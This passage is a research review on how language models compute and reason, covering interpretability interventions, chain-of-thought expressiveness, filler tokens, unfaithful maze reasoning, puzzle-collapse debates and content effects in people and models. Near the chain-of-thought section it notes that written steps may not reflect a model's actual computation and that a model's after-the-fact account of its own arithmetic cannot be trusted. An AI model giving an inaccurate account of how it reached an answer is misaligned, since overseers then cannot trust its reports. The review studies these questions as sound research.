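New inputs are a harder test. When Sutter and colleagues fitted their flexible translation on one set of names and tested it on another, it failed. If it had found a real variable, it should have worked with any name the model can handle. The best test changes the sentence structure as well as the words, since a translation can work for new names and still depend on a familiar sentence pattern.

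An intervention also provides stronger evidence when its effects match predictions about behaviour that researchers didn't use to design it. A learned direction's effect on its training examples doesn't meet this standard, because the search chose the direction for its effect on those answers. A better example is Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Beckmann and Queloz describe how Kenneth Li and colleagues trained probes to read the colour of the disc on each square from the model's activations. The researchers then used the probes to change the model's representation of a disc from black to white, and the model proposed moves that were legal only on the altered board. They had trained the probes to recognise discs, not to change moves, and the rules of Othello determined in advance which moves should become legal.

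Agreement between methods supports a proposed mechanism if the methods can go wrong in different ways. Using learned directions, Wu and colleagues identified two attention heads in layer 8 of GPT-2 as the most important for the name's position. Kevin Wang and colleagues had already found both heads by tracing the circuit component by component. But two methods that both assume linear representations could miss the same things.

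Studying training constrains explanations more than studying only the finished network, because they must also fit the order in which abilities appear. In Nanda's network for modular addition, the frequencies behind the general method grew stronger long before accuracy on new sums rose.

None of these tests can narrow the possible descriptions of a mechanism to one. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that changing the coordinates of an internal variable, or adding a variable that does nothing, always gives another valid circuit. Such variants are harmless if they agree on the steps that matter. When accounts disagree about whether a model stores cases or applies a rule, the tests can still rule some of them out.

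### Several mechanisms at once

Researchers may also find several mechanisms for one skill because the model uses several. Beckmann and Queloz describe language models as containing a hierarchy of mechanisms, from memorised fragments and word-sequence statistics to circuits that apply a general principle. On this view, looking for a single mechanism behind a skill can be a mistake, because different mechanisms may handle different inputs or contribute to the same answer.

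Othello-GPT may track the board for most of a game and use heuristics near the end. Later work found that the model seemed to rely less on its representation of the board in the last moves. The researchers suggested that a simple shortcut takes less computation once few squares are empty.

Partway through training, researchers could test the stored answers and the growing rule in Nanda's network separately, so the network had two mechanisms. In Llama, the apparent heuristics for addition and the circles seem to be two descriptions of one mechanism. They consist of the same neurons, so nobody can disable the heuristics without disabling the circles.

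Ablation can mislead because other components sometimes take over from a disabled one. Wang and colleagues found "backup" heads in GPT-2 that are mostly inactive until researchers disable the main heads. Their activity after ablation doesn't show that the model normally uses two mechanisms.

Like appeals to competence, the idea of parallel mechanisms could explain away any awkward result unless someone specifies which inputs each mechanism handles. For Othello-GPT, the proposal predicts that editing the board representation will change the model's moves less near the end of a game than in the middle.

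## Written reasoning steps and what they show

A model's chain of thought is the text it writes before its final answer. This text often reads like a record of a procedure, so reading it seems a much easier way to find out how the model works than probing or patching its activations. Most experiments on chains of thought use downloadable models or small networks. According to Quanta Magazine, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish the raw chains of thought of their reasoning models.

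### How writing extends the computation

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many sequential steps it can take before producing a token. Earlier layers can't use a result computed in the last layer during the same pass. If the model writes the result down, it becomes part of the input, and the next pass can start from it. A model with 80 layers that writes 100 tokens can pass results through up to 8,000 layers in sequence.

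Suppose a ball is under the second of five cups. Someone swaps the cups in positions 2 and 5, then 1 and 5, then 3 and 4, then 1 and 2. A model that writes the ball's position after each swap outputs "5, 1, 1, 2". It needs only the previous position and the next swap to produce each number. A model that answers immediately has to combine all the swaps within its fixed stack of layers.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much power the written tokens add. Their results depend on how the number of tokens grows with the length of the input, n:

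| Tokens written before the answer | What a transformer can compute |
| --- | --- |
| None | Only problems that it can solve largely in parallel |
| About log n | At most slightly more |
| About n | Anything that a machine with a fixed number of states can do, including the cup game at any length |
| Up to a fixed power of n, such as n² | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that is a fixed power of n |

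Researchers have proved that a transformer can imitate a simple computer by writing one token for each of the computer's steps. With no limit on the number of tokens, it can carry out any computation, according to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026).

The proofs assume a slightly idealised transformer, and the limits on models that answer immediately rest on widely believed but unproved conjectures. Those limits also concern inputs of unlimited length. With a limited number of swaps, a network could combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, so ten layers might in principle be enough for about a thousand. The proofs show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will produce them.

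Writing out reasoning steps helps models a great deal in practice. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list of words with a number for each, then asked them to look up a series of words and keep a running total of their numbers. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 couldn't manage even four steps. DeepSeek-R1, which was trained to reason in writing, managed over 100, and GPT-5 managed over 2,100.

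### Dots instead of steps

Extra tokens could also help without storing any readable result, since each one gives the network another position at which to compute. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) tested this in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* with a four-layer transformer trained from scratch. It received a list of short digit strings, such as 05, 75, 22 and 13, and had to decide whether the list contained three strings whose digits in each place sum to a multiple of 10. Here the answer is yes, because 75, 22 and 13 give 7 + 2 + 1 = 10 and 5 + 2 + 3 = 10.

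With twelve strings in the list, networks that answered immediately were right 66% of the time, close to chance, while those that had a row of dots between the question and the answer were right every time.

The networks learned to use the dots only under special conditions. Half of their training examples contained dots, and the other half contained a chain of thought that listed the sum of each pair of strings. None of these sums depends on another, so a network can compute them all at once, at different dots. Networks trained only on dots did no better than those that answered immediately. When the steps in the written examples depended on earlier results, eight of nine networks failed to learn to use the dots.

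Dots could not replace the written numbers in a long cup game. A dot is the same token whatever the network has just computed, so it can't carry a result back to the first layer. Dots let the network do more computations in parallel, but not a longer sequence of steps.

Filler dots did not help older commercial models such as GPT-3.5 on standard benchmarks, but they do help some newer models, without special training. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) tested two large downloadable models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, in *Reading Between the Dots*. Filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61% on systems of equations, and from 54% to 72% on questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?"

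The researchers could read intermediate values, such as Mozart's age, from the activations at the dots. They copied those activations from one question into another that added the same number to a different fact. The first question's answer rose from about 96th place to 11th among the model's candidates, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. The dots were therefore part of the computation, although a reader could learn nothing from the dots themselves.

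The same method showed that written steps can match the model's internal computation. When DeepSeek V3 solved the equations in words and numbers, each intermediate value became readable in its activations just before the model wrote it.

### Mazes with the wrong working

*Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025), from Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University, tested whether the steps need to be correct. The researchers trained transformers with about 380 million weights to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Some networks learned to write only the solution. Others learned to write out the steps of A*, a standard search algorithm, before each solution. A third set trained on the same mazes and solutions, but with A* steps from a different maze.

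The table shows how many test mazes the networks solved after training on mazes without loops:

| Steps in the training examples | Same kind of maze | Mazes with long corridors | Caves with loops |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Correct | 79.9% | 54.0% | 0.0% |
| From another maze | 83.3% | 52.6% | 11.7% |

In a second experiment, with randomly placed walls, networks trained on mismatched steps scored 89%, compared with 56% for those trained on correct steps. The networks trained on mismatched steps never wrote a valid search of the maze they were solving.

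Networks trained on correct reasoning steps sometimes reached the right answer through invalid ones. On mazes with random walls, 81% of their correct solutions had valid steps. Reinforcement learning then raised the share of mazes solved from 56% to 89%, but the share of correct solutions with valid steps fell to 43%.

This is strong evidence that writing steps can help a network even if the steps make no sense as an account of what it is doing. It doesn't show that a network ignores correct steps once it has learned to write them, because the researchers swapped the steps in the training examples, not the steps written by a trained network. The mismatched steps may have helped in the same way as the dots. Researchers could test this by looking for the real maze's path in the activations, as Brauer and colleagues looked for sums.

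*State over Tokens* (2025) distinguishes reasoning tokens, which carry information from one run of the network to the next, from reasoning text, which is what those tokens mean to someone who reads them as English. The tokens can carry this information even if the text is misleading. In *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025), removing everything except numbers and symbols from the written steps had little effect on accuracy, so the intermediate results mattered much more than the sentences around them.

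A network can also learn the style of a procedure without learning how to extend it. The Decoder's *Yet another study doubts that LLM reasoning shows true logic* describes another Arizona State study, in which a model learned to transform four-letter words step by step. Given words of three or five letters, it added or removed characters to keep to the usual number of steps. This is good evidence that the model was imitating, but it was small and had seen only a narrow set of examples.

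### Steps that barely affect the answer

Large reasoning models write long solutions to mathematics problems, and Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, measured how much each step contributes. Suppose one step is "12 × 4 = 48". The researchers change the numbers slightly, ask the model for its final answer straight away, and record how much the probability of its original answer changes. They do this once with the earlier steps intact and once after altering the numbers in those steps too. The score is the average size of the two changes:

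score = ½ (|change with earlier steps intact| + |change with earlier steps altered|)

If the probability falls from 0.90 to 0.84 in the first test and from 0.30 to 0.20 in the second, the score is 0.08. Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if its score is 0.005 or less.

On MATH, a set of competition problems, nearly 60% of the steps that Qwen3.6-35B wrote were decorative by this measure, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Removing the lower-scoring half of Nemotron's steps hardly affected its accuracy, but removing the highest-scoring steps quickly lowered it. Some of the written steps therefore affect the answer.

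The true share of useless steps may be smaller than these figures. The score measures a step's effect on an immediate answer, not on the steps the model would have written next. An early step that leads the model to a good method could get a low score because the model can't yet answer the question with or without it. Later steps did tend to score higher. The pruning experiment doesn't settle this, because the remaining steps may contain results that the deleted ones helped the model find.

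A chain of thought is better evidence of a procedure if the model fails without it and if changing a step affects the answer as the procedure predicts. In the cup game, an experimenter could change the first written position from 5 to 3. A model that uses its written steps should then finish with the ball at position 4. If it still answers 2, it is tracking the ball in some other way. An explanation that a model gives after its answer can't have contributed to that answer, which is one reason to distrust accounts like the one Claude gave of adding 36 and 59.

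### The Illusion of Thinking

The best-known criticism of written reasoning comes from Apple. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models on four puzzles that they could make larger without changing the rules:

- *Tower of Hanoi.* Move n disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
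- *Checker Jumping.* Make n red and n blue checkers change places by sliding and jumping. This takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- *River Crossing.* Take n actors and their agents across a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- *Blocks World.* Rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

The models, which included o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved the small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to almost zero once the puzzles passed a certain size. In the Tower of Hanoi, the collapse began at seven or eight disks. Near that point the models also began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution algorithm made no difference.

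The number of moves a puzzle required did not predict how hard it was. Claude almost always solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models' training data may have included few of them.

Lawsen (2025) pointed out in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, yet Shojaee and colleagues had counted models as failing these puzzles. They have since removed the puzzles, but reply that the models were already failing with three pairs, which is solvable.

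Lawsen also argued that models cut their answers short because the lists of moves were so long. But at about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for a full solution with 12 disks, and Lawsen accepts that the collapse came at well below 12. With eight disks, the first wrong move was typically around the 40th of 255, so running out of space can't be the main explanation.

When Lawsen asked for a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 15 disks, several models usually wrote a correct one. The test was small, and the models had probably seen this textbook program many times. The result shows that they could state the rule, which is a different ability from carrying it out for hundreds of moves.

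A sudden collapse doesn't show that a model lacks the rule. Suppose a model gets each move right 99% of the time and can't recover from a mistake:

| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 31 | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% |

Sinha and colleagues therefore blame such failures on mistakes in execution. If the models already knew the algorithm, this would also explain why supplying it didn't help. But a constant rate of random mistakes doesn't explain all of Apple's results, because Claude's mistakes depended on the size of the puzzle as well as the number of moves. Claude went wrong before the 50th move with 12 disks, yet got past the 100th with 10.

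Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, so that no single answer was long. It still struggled with the Tower of Hanoi from about eight disks. But in River Crossing it reliably took 100 actor-agent pairs across in a boat for four, which requires nearly 200 moves. That boat makes the puzzle easy, because one pair can ferry the others across one pair at a time. The model had much more trouble with five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work.

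Later studies disagree about what such results mean. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) reports abrupt declines again, this time in tests of six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine puzzles. The researchers expected a model that uses an algorithm to get worse gradually, so they took the abrupt declines as a sign that the models were using heuristics. But a small, constant error rate per move can also cause an abrupt decline in the Tower of Hanoi, where each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves.

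*Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about Gemini 3 Pro on block-stacking puzzles. The model's reasoning grew in proportion to the length of the plan, and the model still did well when the researchers disguised the puzzle. The researchers infer that it works through the blocks in order, as an algorithm would. Part of their evidence is the model's own account of its steps, which is weaker support than its success on the disguised puzzles.

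In Quanta Magazine, Bubeck of OpenAI attributed Apple's puzzle results, among others, to a training quirk that he said GPT-5.5 and later models don't have. None of these puzzle studies tested those models, so they can't confirm or refute his claim. It is plausible, because newer models have written long proofs that a single false step could have ruined.

### New proofs and approximate retrieval

In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a geometry conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős had made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. AI had already contributed to research mathematics. In one project that Quanta Magazine describes, Google DeepMind and the mathematician Terence Tao used AI to rediscover or improve the solutions to 67 problems.

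A model that produces a new proof can't have recalled the whole proof, because nobody had written it before. The definitions, lemmas and standard techniques in it may still all come from the training text, just as human mathematicians learn them from books and papers.

Kambhampati doesn't dispute the results and told Quanta Magazine that "we are in wondrous times". He hypothesizes that models achieve them through "approximate retrieval". He compares written reasoning to mumbling to jog one's memory, where the words matter only if they bring up something useful. In his view, a model has absorbed many examples of what reasoning steps look like and stitches similar steps together into a plausible result, which can then be checked. He thinks models mostly don't learn the algorithm behind those steps.

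A model that wrote merely plausible steps would rarely produce a long, correct proof. If it got each step of a 200-step proof right 95% of the time and never corrected itself, it would produce a correct proof about once in 28,500 attempts (0.95²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.000035). A system that makes many attempts and has a reliable checker could still succeed.

That explanation is harder to apply to the unit distance problem. Quanta Magazine reports that the model solved it in one shot, and Bubeck denied that it had relied on an outside proof checker. The model must have made far fewer mistakes than in this example, or found and corrected them as it went, and an account based on retrieval has to explain how.

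Several other explanations remain possible. The model may have combined known methods in a new way, or used an analogy to transfer a construction from another problem. It may have searched through many ideas and kept those that passed its own checks, which is a natural way to find a counterexample. Or it may have applied general proof procedures that work in any subject. A single proof could involve all of these. For example, analogy could supply the ideas for a search.

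The public record doesn't show how the model found the unit distance proof. OpenAI released a summary of the chain of thought that two experts had rewritten with the help of Codex, another of the company's models. A summary can show which ideas led to the proof, but the experiments with dots and mazes suggest that even the original text might not fully explain where those ideas came from.

If approximate retrieval includes every new combination of learned ideas, it also includes most human proofs and excludes nothing. Researchers could test a narrower version by training a model only on mathematics that predates a certain technique, then giving it problems that seem to require that technique. A model that invented the technique could not have retrieved it, but might still have reached it by analogy or search.

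## The influence of content on reasoning in people and models

Many critics who say that language models only match patterns point to the same kind of failure. A model solves a problem, someone changes a detail that has no bearing on the answer, and the model gets the new version wrong. The critics then contrast models with people. Their argument has four steps:

1. A system that reasons applies the same operation whatever the problem is about.
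2. Language models make new errors when only irrelevant content changes.
3. People don't.
4. So people reason, while language models match patterns.

The first step is too strong, because a system can apply a rule unreliably and make more mistakes with unfamiliar material. There is good evidence for the second step, such as GPT-5.2's lower scores on ARC puzzles written with symbols instead of digits. Psychologists had evidence against the third step, a claim about human behaviour, decades before language models existed. They call it a content effect when logically irrelevant subject matter changes accuracy.

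### Four cards

The best-known example is a task that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Participants see four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides show D, F, 3 and 7. Participants must say which cards they need to turn over to check the rule "if a card has a D on one side, it has a 3 on the other".

| Card | Could its hidden side break the rule? |
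| --- | --- |
| D | Yes, if the number isn't 3 |
| F | No, because the rule doesn't mention F |
| 3 | No, because the rule allows any letter with a 3 |
| 7 | Yes, if the letter is D |

The answer is D and 7. Most people choose D, but they choose 3 much more often than 7. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) cites a study in which even academic mathematicians solved an abstract version of the task less than half the time.

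Many more people choose the right cards when the cards stand for drinkers and the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21. If the cards show beer, soda, 25 and 16, the right ones to check are beer and 16. The logical form is the same, but the task is slightly different because people are now looking for someone who breaks a rule instead of testing whether a claim is true.

Beliefs also affect how people judge arguments. If all students read and some readers write essays, it doesn't follow that some students write essays, because the readers who write them might all be non-students. People often accept this argument anyway, but they are much less likely to accept it when "are professors" replaces "write essays". In a 1983 experiment by Jonathan Evans and colleagues, people accepted invalid arguments about 90% of the time if the conclusion was believable.

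### The same effects in language models

Lampinen and colleagues wrote new problems of these kinds and gave them to nearly 1,000 people and five language models, including GPT-3.5 and versions of Google's PaLM 2. On simple comparisons, such as what follows if puddles are bigger than seas, people and models were accurate and content made little difference. On the harder arguments, people and all the models did better when the logically correct answer agreed with common beliefs. Realistic rules also made the card task easier for people and for three of the models, though the evidence was weaker for the other two.

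People's and models' errors on the card task were less alike. People tended to pick the two cards the rule mentions, like D and 3 in the original. The models made this mistake less often, but were more likely than people to pick a card like F, which the rule doesn't mention. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that people and models may arrive at their answers differently, although the models' errors depended somewhat on how the researchers scored their answers.

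A model may show content effects because it copied human mistakes from its training text, or because it learned to favour believable conclusions, since most of the text it had to predict was believable. If it copied the mistakes, its resemblance to people would be weak evidence that the two use similar mechanisms. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Soup on the table

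Logic puzzles are unusual, so the third step of the argument might still hold for everyday thinking. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, tested this with short stories about cause and effect. In one, soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the question is whether the soup gets warmer or colder. In another, a painting is north of Ali, Ali turns around, and the question is whether the painting is now north or south of Ali.

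The 142 people in the main experiment were right 71% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 90% and GPT-5.2 scored 87%. The June version of the paper covered 25 models, and its revised appendices cover 42 downloadable models plus the proprietary ones.

People's accuracy depended on details that shouldn't matter. They were right 61% of the time about whether a distant place such as a city was still north of Ali, but only 50% of the time about a nearby object such as a painting. They were right 93% of the time when an action changed an object's state, but 77% when it didn't. Most people got the soup question wrong, yet they usually succeeded when they had to work backwards. For example, when told that Ali turned on the stove and the soup got colder, they inferred that the soup was on the table.

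Studdiford and Lupyan also wrote sets of 16 stories that differed by a single noun. In one set, Ali turns on the stove while a food or drink is on the table, and the expected answer is "colder" whichever item it is. The rate of correct answers was 79% for coffee and under 1% for stew. The June version of the paper had described people as fairly accurate about stew and mostly wrong about broth, so the ranking of particular foods is less certain than the fact that accuracy differs among them.

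Inattention is unlikely to explain most of the errors. The researchers had excluded people who failed attention checks or answered too quickly. With a separate group, they waited until later in the session and then repeated each question that a person had got wrong. The odds of a wrong answer were 3.8 times as high if the person had been wrong the first time. Random guessing wouldn't produce this pattern, although a habit of skimming over the word "table" might.

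Some of the errors are debatable. In one story, a wine glass is on an unnamed surface, Ali bumps it, and the wine spills on the floor. The expected answer, which only 27% of people gave, is that the glass was on the floor, but wine from a glass on a table can also reach the floor. In another story, Ali throws a bowling ball that is close by, and the expected answer is that the ball is still close.

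The difference between coffee and stew may also be more reasonable than it looks. People cook stew on a stove, and storytellers don't usually mention a stove for no reason, so a reader may assume that the stew ends up on it. Fewer people heat coffee that way. If so, the noun changes how the reader interprets the story, and the reader may then reason well about the situation as they understand it.

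### Which attention heads make a model resemble people?

The models that resembled people most were not the most accurate. In the June version, Google's Gemma 3 27B was the most similar to people. Its scores correlated with people's at 0.84 across types of question, but explained only 28% of the variation between individual questions.

Researchers can inspect the internals of the Gemma models, so Studdiford and Lupyan examined them to find out what produces the resemblance. For each story, they prepared three substitutions that don't change the correct answer, such as "statue" for "painting", and three that do, such as "South" for "North". They classified attention heads as content-sensitive if they responded mainly to the first kind of substitution, and as abstraction-sensitive if they responded mainly to the second. They then disabled each kind of head and, for comparison, heads chosen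 at random.

The table shows how the correlation between the model's scores and people's accuracy changed, compared with disabling random heads:

| Disabled heads | Gemma 4 12B | Average over 15 models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Content-sensitive | −0.21 | −0.12 |
| Abstraction-sensitive | −0.01 | +0.01 |

The models' resemblance to people therefore depends on heads that respond to details such as the kind of food. Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that everyday reasoning in both people and models is closer to pattern-matching than to using an abstract model of the world. They use "pattern-matching" to mean responding to the whole situation, including its particular objects, instead of first extracting a structure such as "X is north of Y". They suggest this is usually an advantage because details often matter in real life.

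The experiment explains human-like errors better than correct answers. On average across the 15 models, accuracy was lower after disabling the content-sensitive heads than after disabling random ones, but in Gemma 4 12B it was higher. Disabling the abstraction-sensitive heads lowered accuracy no more than disabling random ones did, so the experiment doesn't show which components produce correct answers. Perceptrons, which the researchers didn't sort in this way, may do much of the computation behind those answers.

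The evidence for a link to human mechanisms is weaker still, because nobody can run the same test by disabling parts of a person's brain. In the June version, the researchers predicted people's accuracy from how widely the most influential heads spread their attention. Across the main set of questions, these heads did not predict accuracy significantly better than randomly chosen heads from the same model.

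The results also don't extend to the strongest models. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-R1 were more accurate than people and matched the human pattern of errors less closely than the best Gemma models did. Studdiford and Lupyan accessed both models through an online service and didn't examine their internals. These models may have the same content-sensitive heads along with something that corrects for them, or they may solve the problems differently.

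### An ability that shows unevenly

Another reading is that people and models have abstract abilities, but content affects how reliably they use them. This reading again separates competence from performance, so it needs evidence, independent of the failures, that the ability exists.

In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) asked ten models to judge whether short arguments were valid. Some conclusions were true ("some dogs are canines") and others were false ("some dogs are cats"). The table shows the accuracy of one model, Qwen2.5-32B, when it answered immediately and when it wrote out its reasoning first.

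| Argument | Immediate answer | With written steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Valid, true conclusion | 100% | 98.7% |
| Valid, false conclusion | 60.9% | 93.1% |
| Invalid, true conclusion | 67.5% | 86.6% |
| Invalid, false conclusion | 98.0% | 100% |

The content effect here is the average advantage when truth and validity agree. For immediate answers, that is ½ × [(100 − 60.9) + (98.0 − 67.5)], or about 35 percentage points. Writing out the steps reduced it to about 10 points. In Qwen3-14B, a newer model, the effect fell from 21 points to about 1.

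The researchers also compared the models' internal codes for "valid" and "true". They took a model's average activations before it answered "valid" and subtracted the average before it answered "invalid". They did the same with "true" and "false" in a separate task. The resulting vectors pointed in similar directions (a similarity of 0.53 to 0.64, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions). Adding the vector for "true" could make a model judge an invalid argument valid. When the researchers corrected for the overlap, the content effect shrank and accuracy improved.

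The models therefore had information about validity that they didn't fully use in their immediate answers. That supports the idea that the ability is uneven, but the improvement with written steps is harder to interpret. Writing out steps gives a model extra computation, so it may be using a different procedure rather than applying the same one more reliably.

*Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (2024) found a similar mixture at the level of components. A circuit for judging such arguments works across different subject matter, while additional attention heads bring in knowledge of the world. The circuit was necessary and sufficient only for forms of argument on which the models were at least 60% accurate. The paper concludes that the models learn procedures that transfer to new content, but not general logical operations. The word-dependent traces in Llama's codes for A and B would be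 consistent with this.

One way around the problem is to have a separate program do the inference. In *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), a language model translates an argument into logical formulas, and the program checks whether the conclusion follows. The meanings of the words can't affect this check, though they could still affect the translation.

Evidence also suggests that people can reason logically without depending on their language system. Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning…*, scanned healthy adults and found that language areas of the brain responded little or not at all to the demands of logical reasoning. They also tested two people with severe aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage, who did no better than chance on tests of understanding sentences. Both could still work out rules for lists of numbers, such as the one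 that turns 5, 7 into 7, 5, 7.

This is evidence against treating all human reasoning as a by-product of patterns in language. It doesn't show that the reasoning is free of content effects or that it works by rules, because knowing where in the brain reasoning happens isn't enough to determine its steps. Studdiford and Lupyan's kind of pattern-matching doesn't have to depend on language either.

### What shared errors say about mechanism

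Content affects people's reasoning too, so anyone who takes content effects as proof that a system doesn't reason has to say the same about people. Most would rather accept that reasoning can depend on content. Critics can still argue from the details, for example that a model fails when a problem is changed in ways that wouldn't trouble people, but they then have to test people on the same changes.

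The comparison can't establish that people and models share a mechanism, because different mechanisms can do better on familiar content. On Wason's task, people and models showed similar content effects but made different mistakes.

A more useful test is whether the effect shrinks when the solver has more time or space to work. If a system knows the general rule but makes mistakes applying it, careful work should help most with unfamiliar content, where it makes more mistakes. The Qwen models improved in this way, but people on the card task did not. The slowest 15%, who spent over 80 seconds on it, beat chance with realistic rules but stayed close to chance with abstract ones. Slow solvers may differ from fast ones in other ways, so a better experiment would give the same people more time and see which errors disappear.
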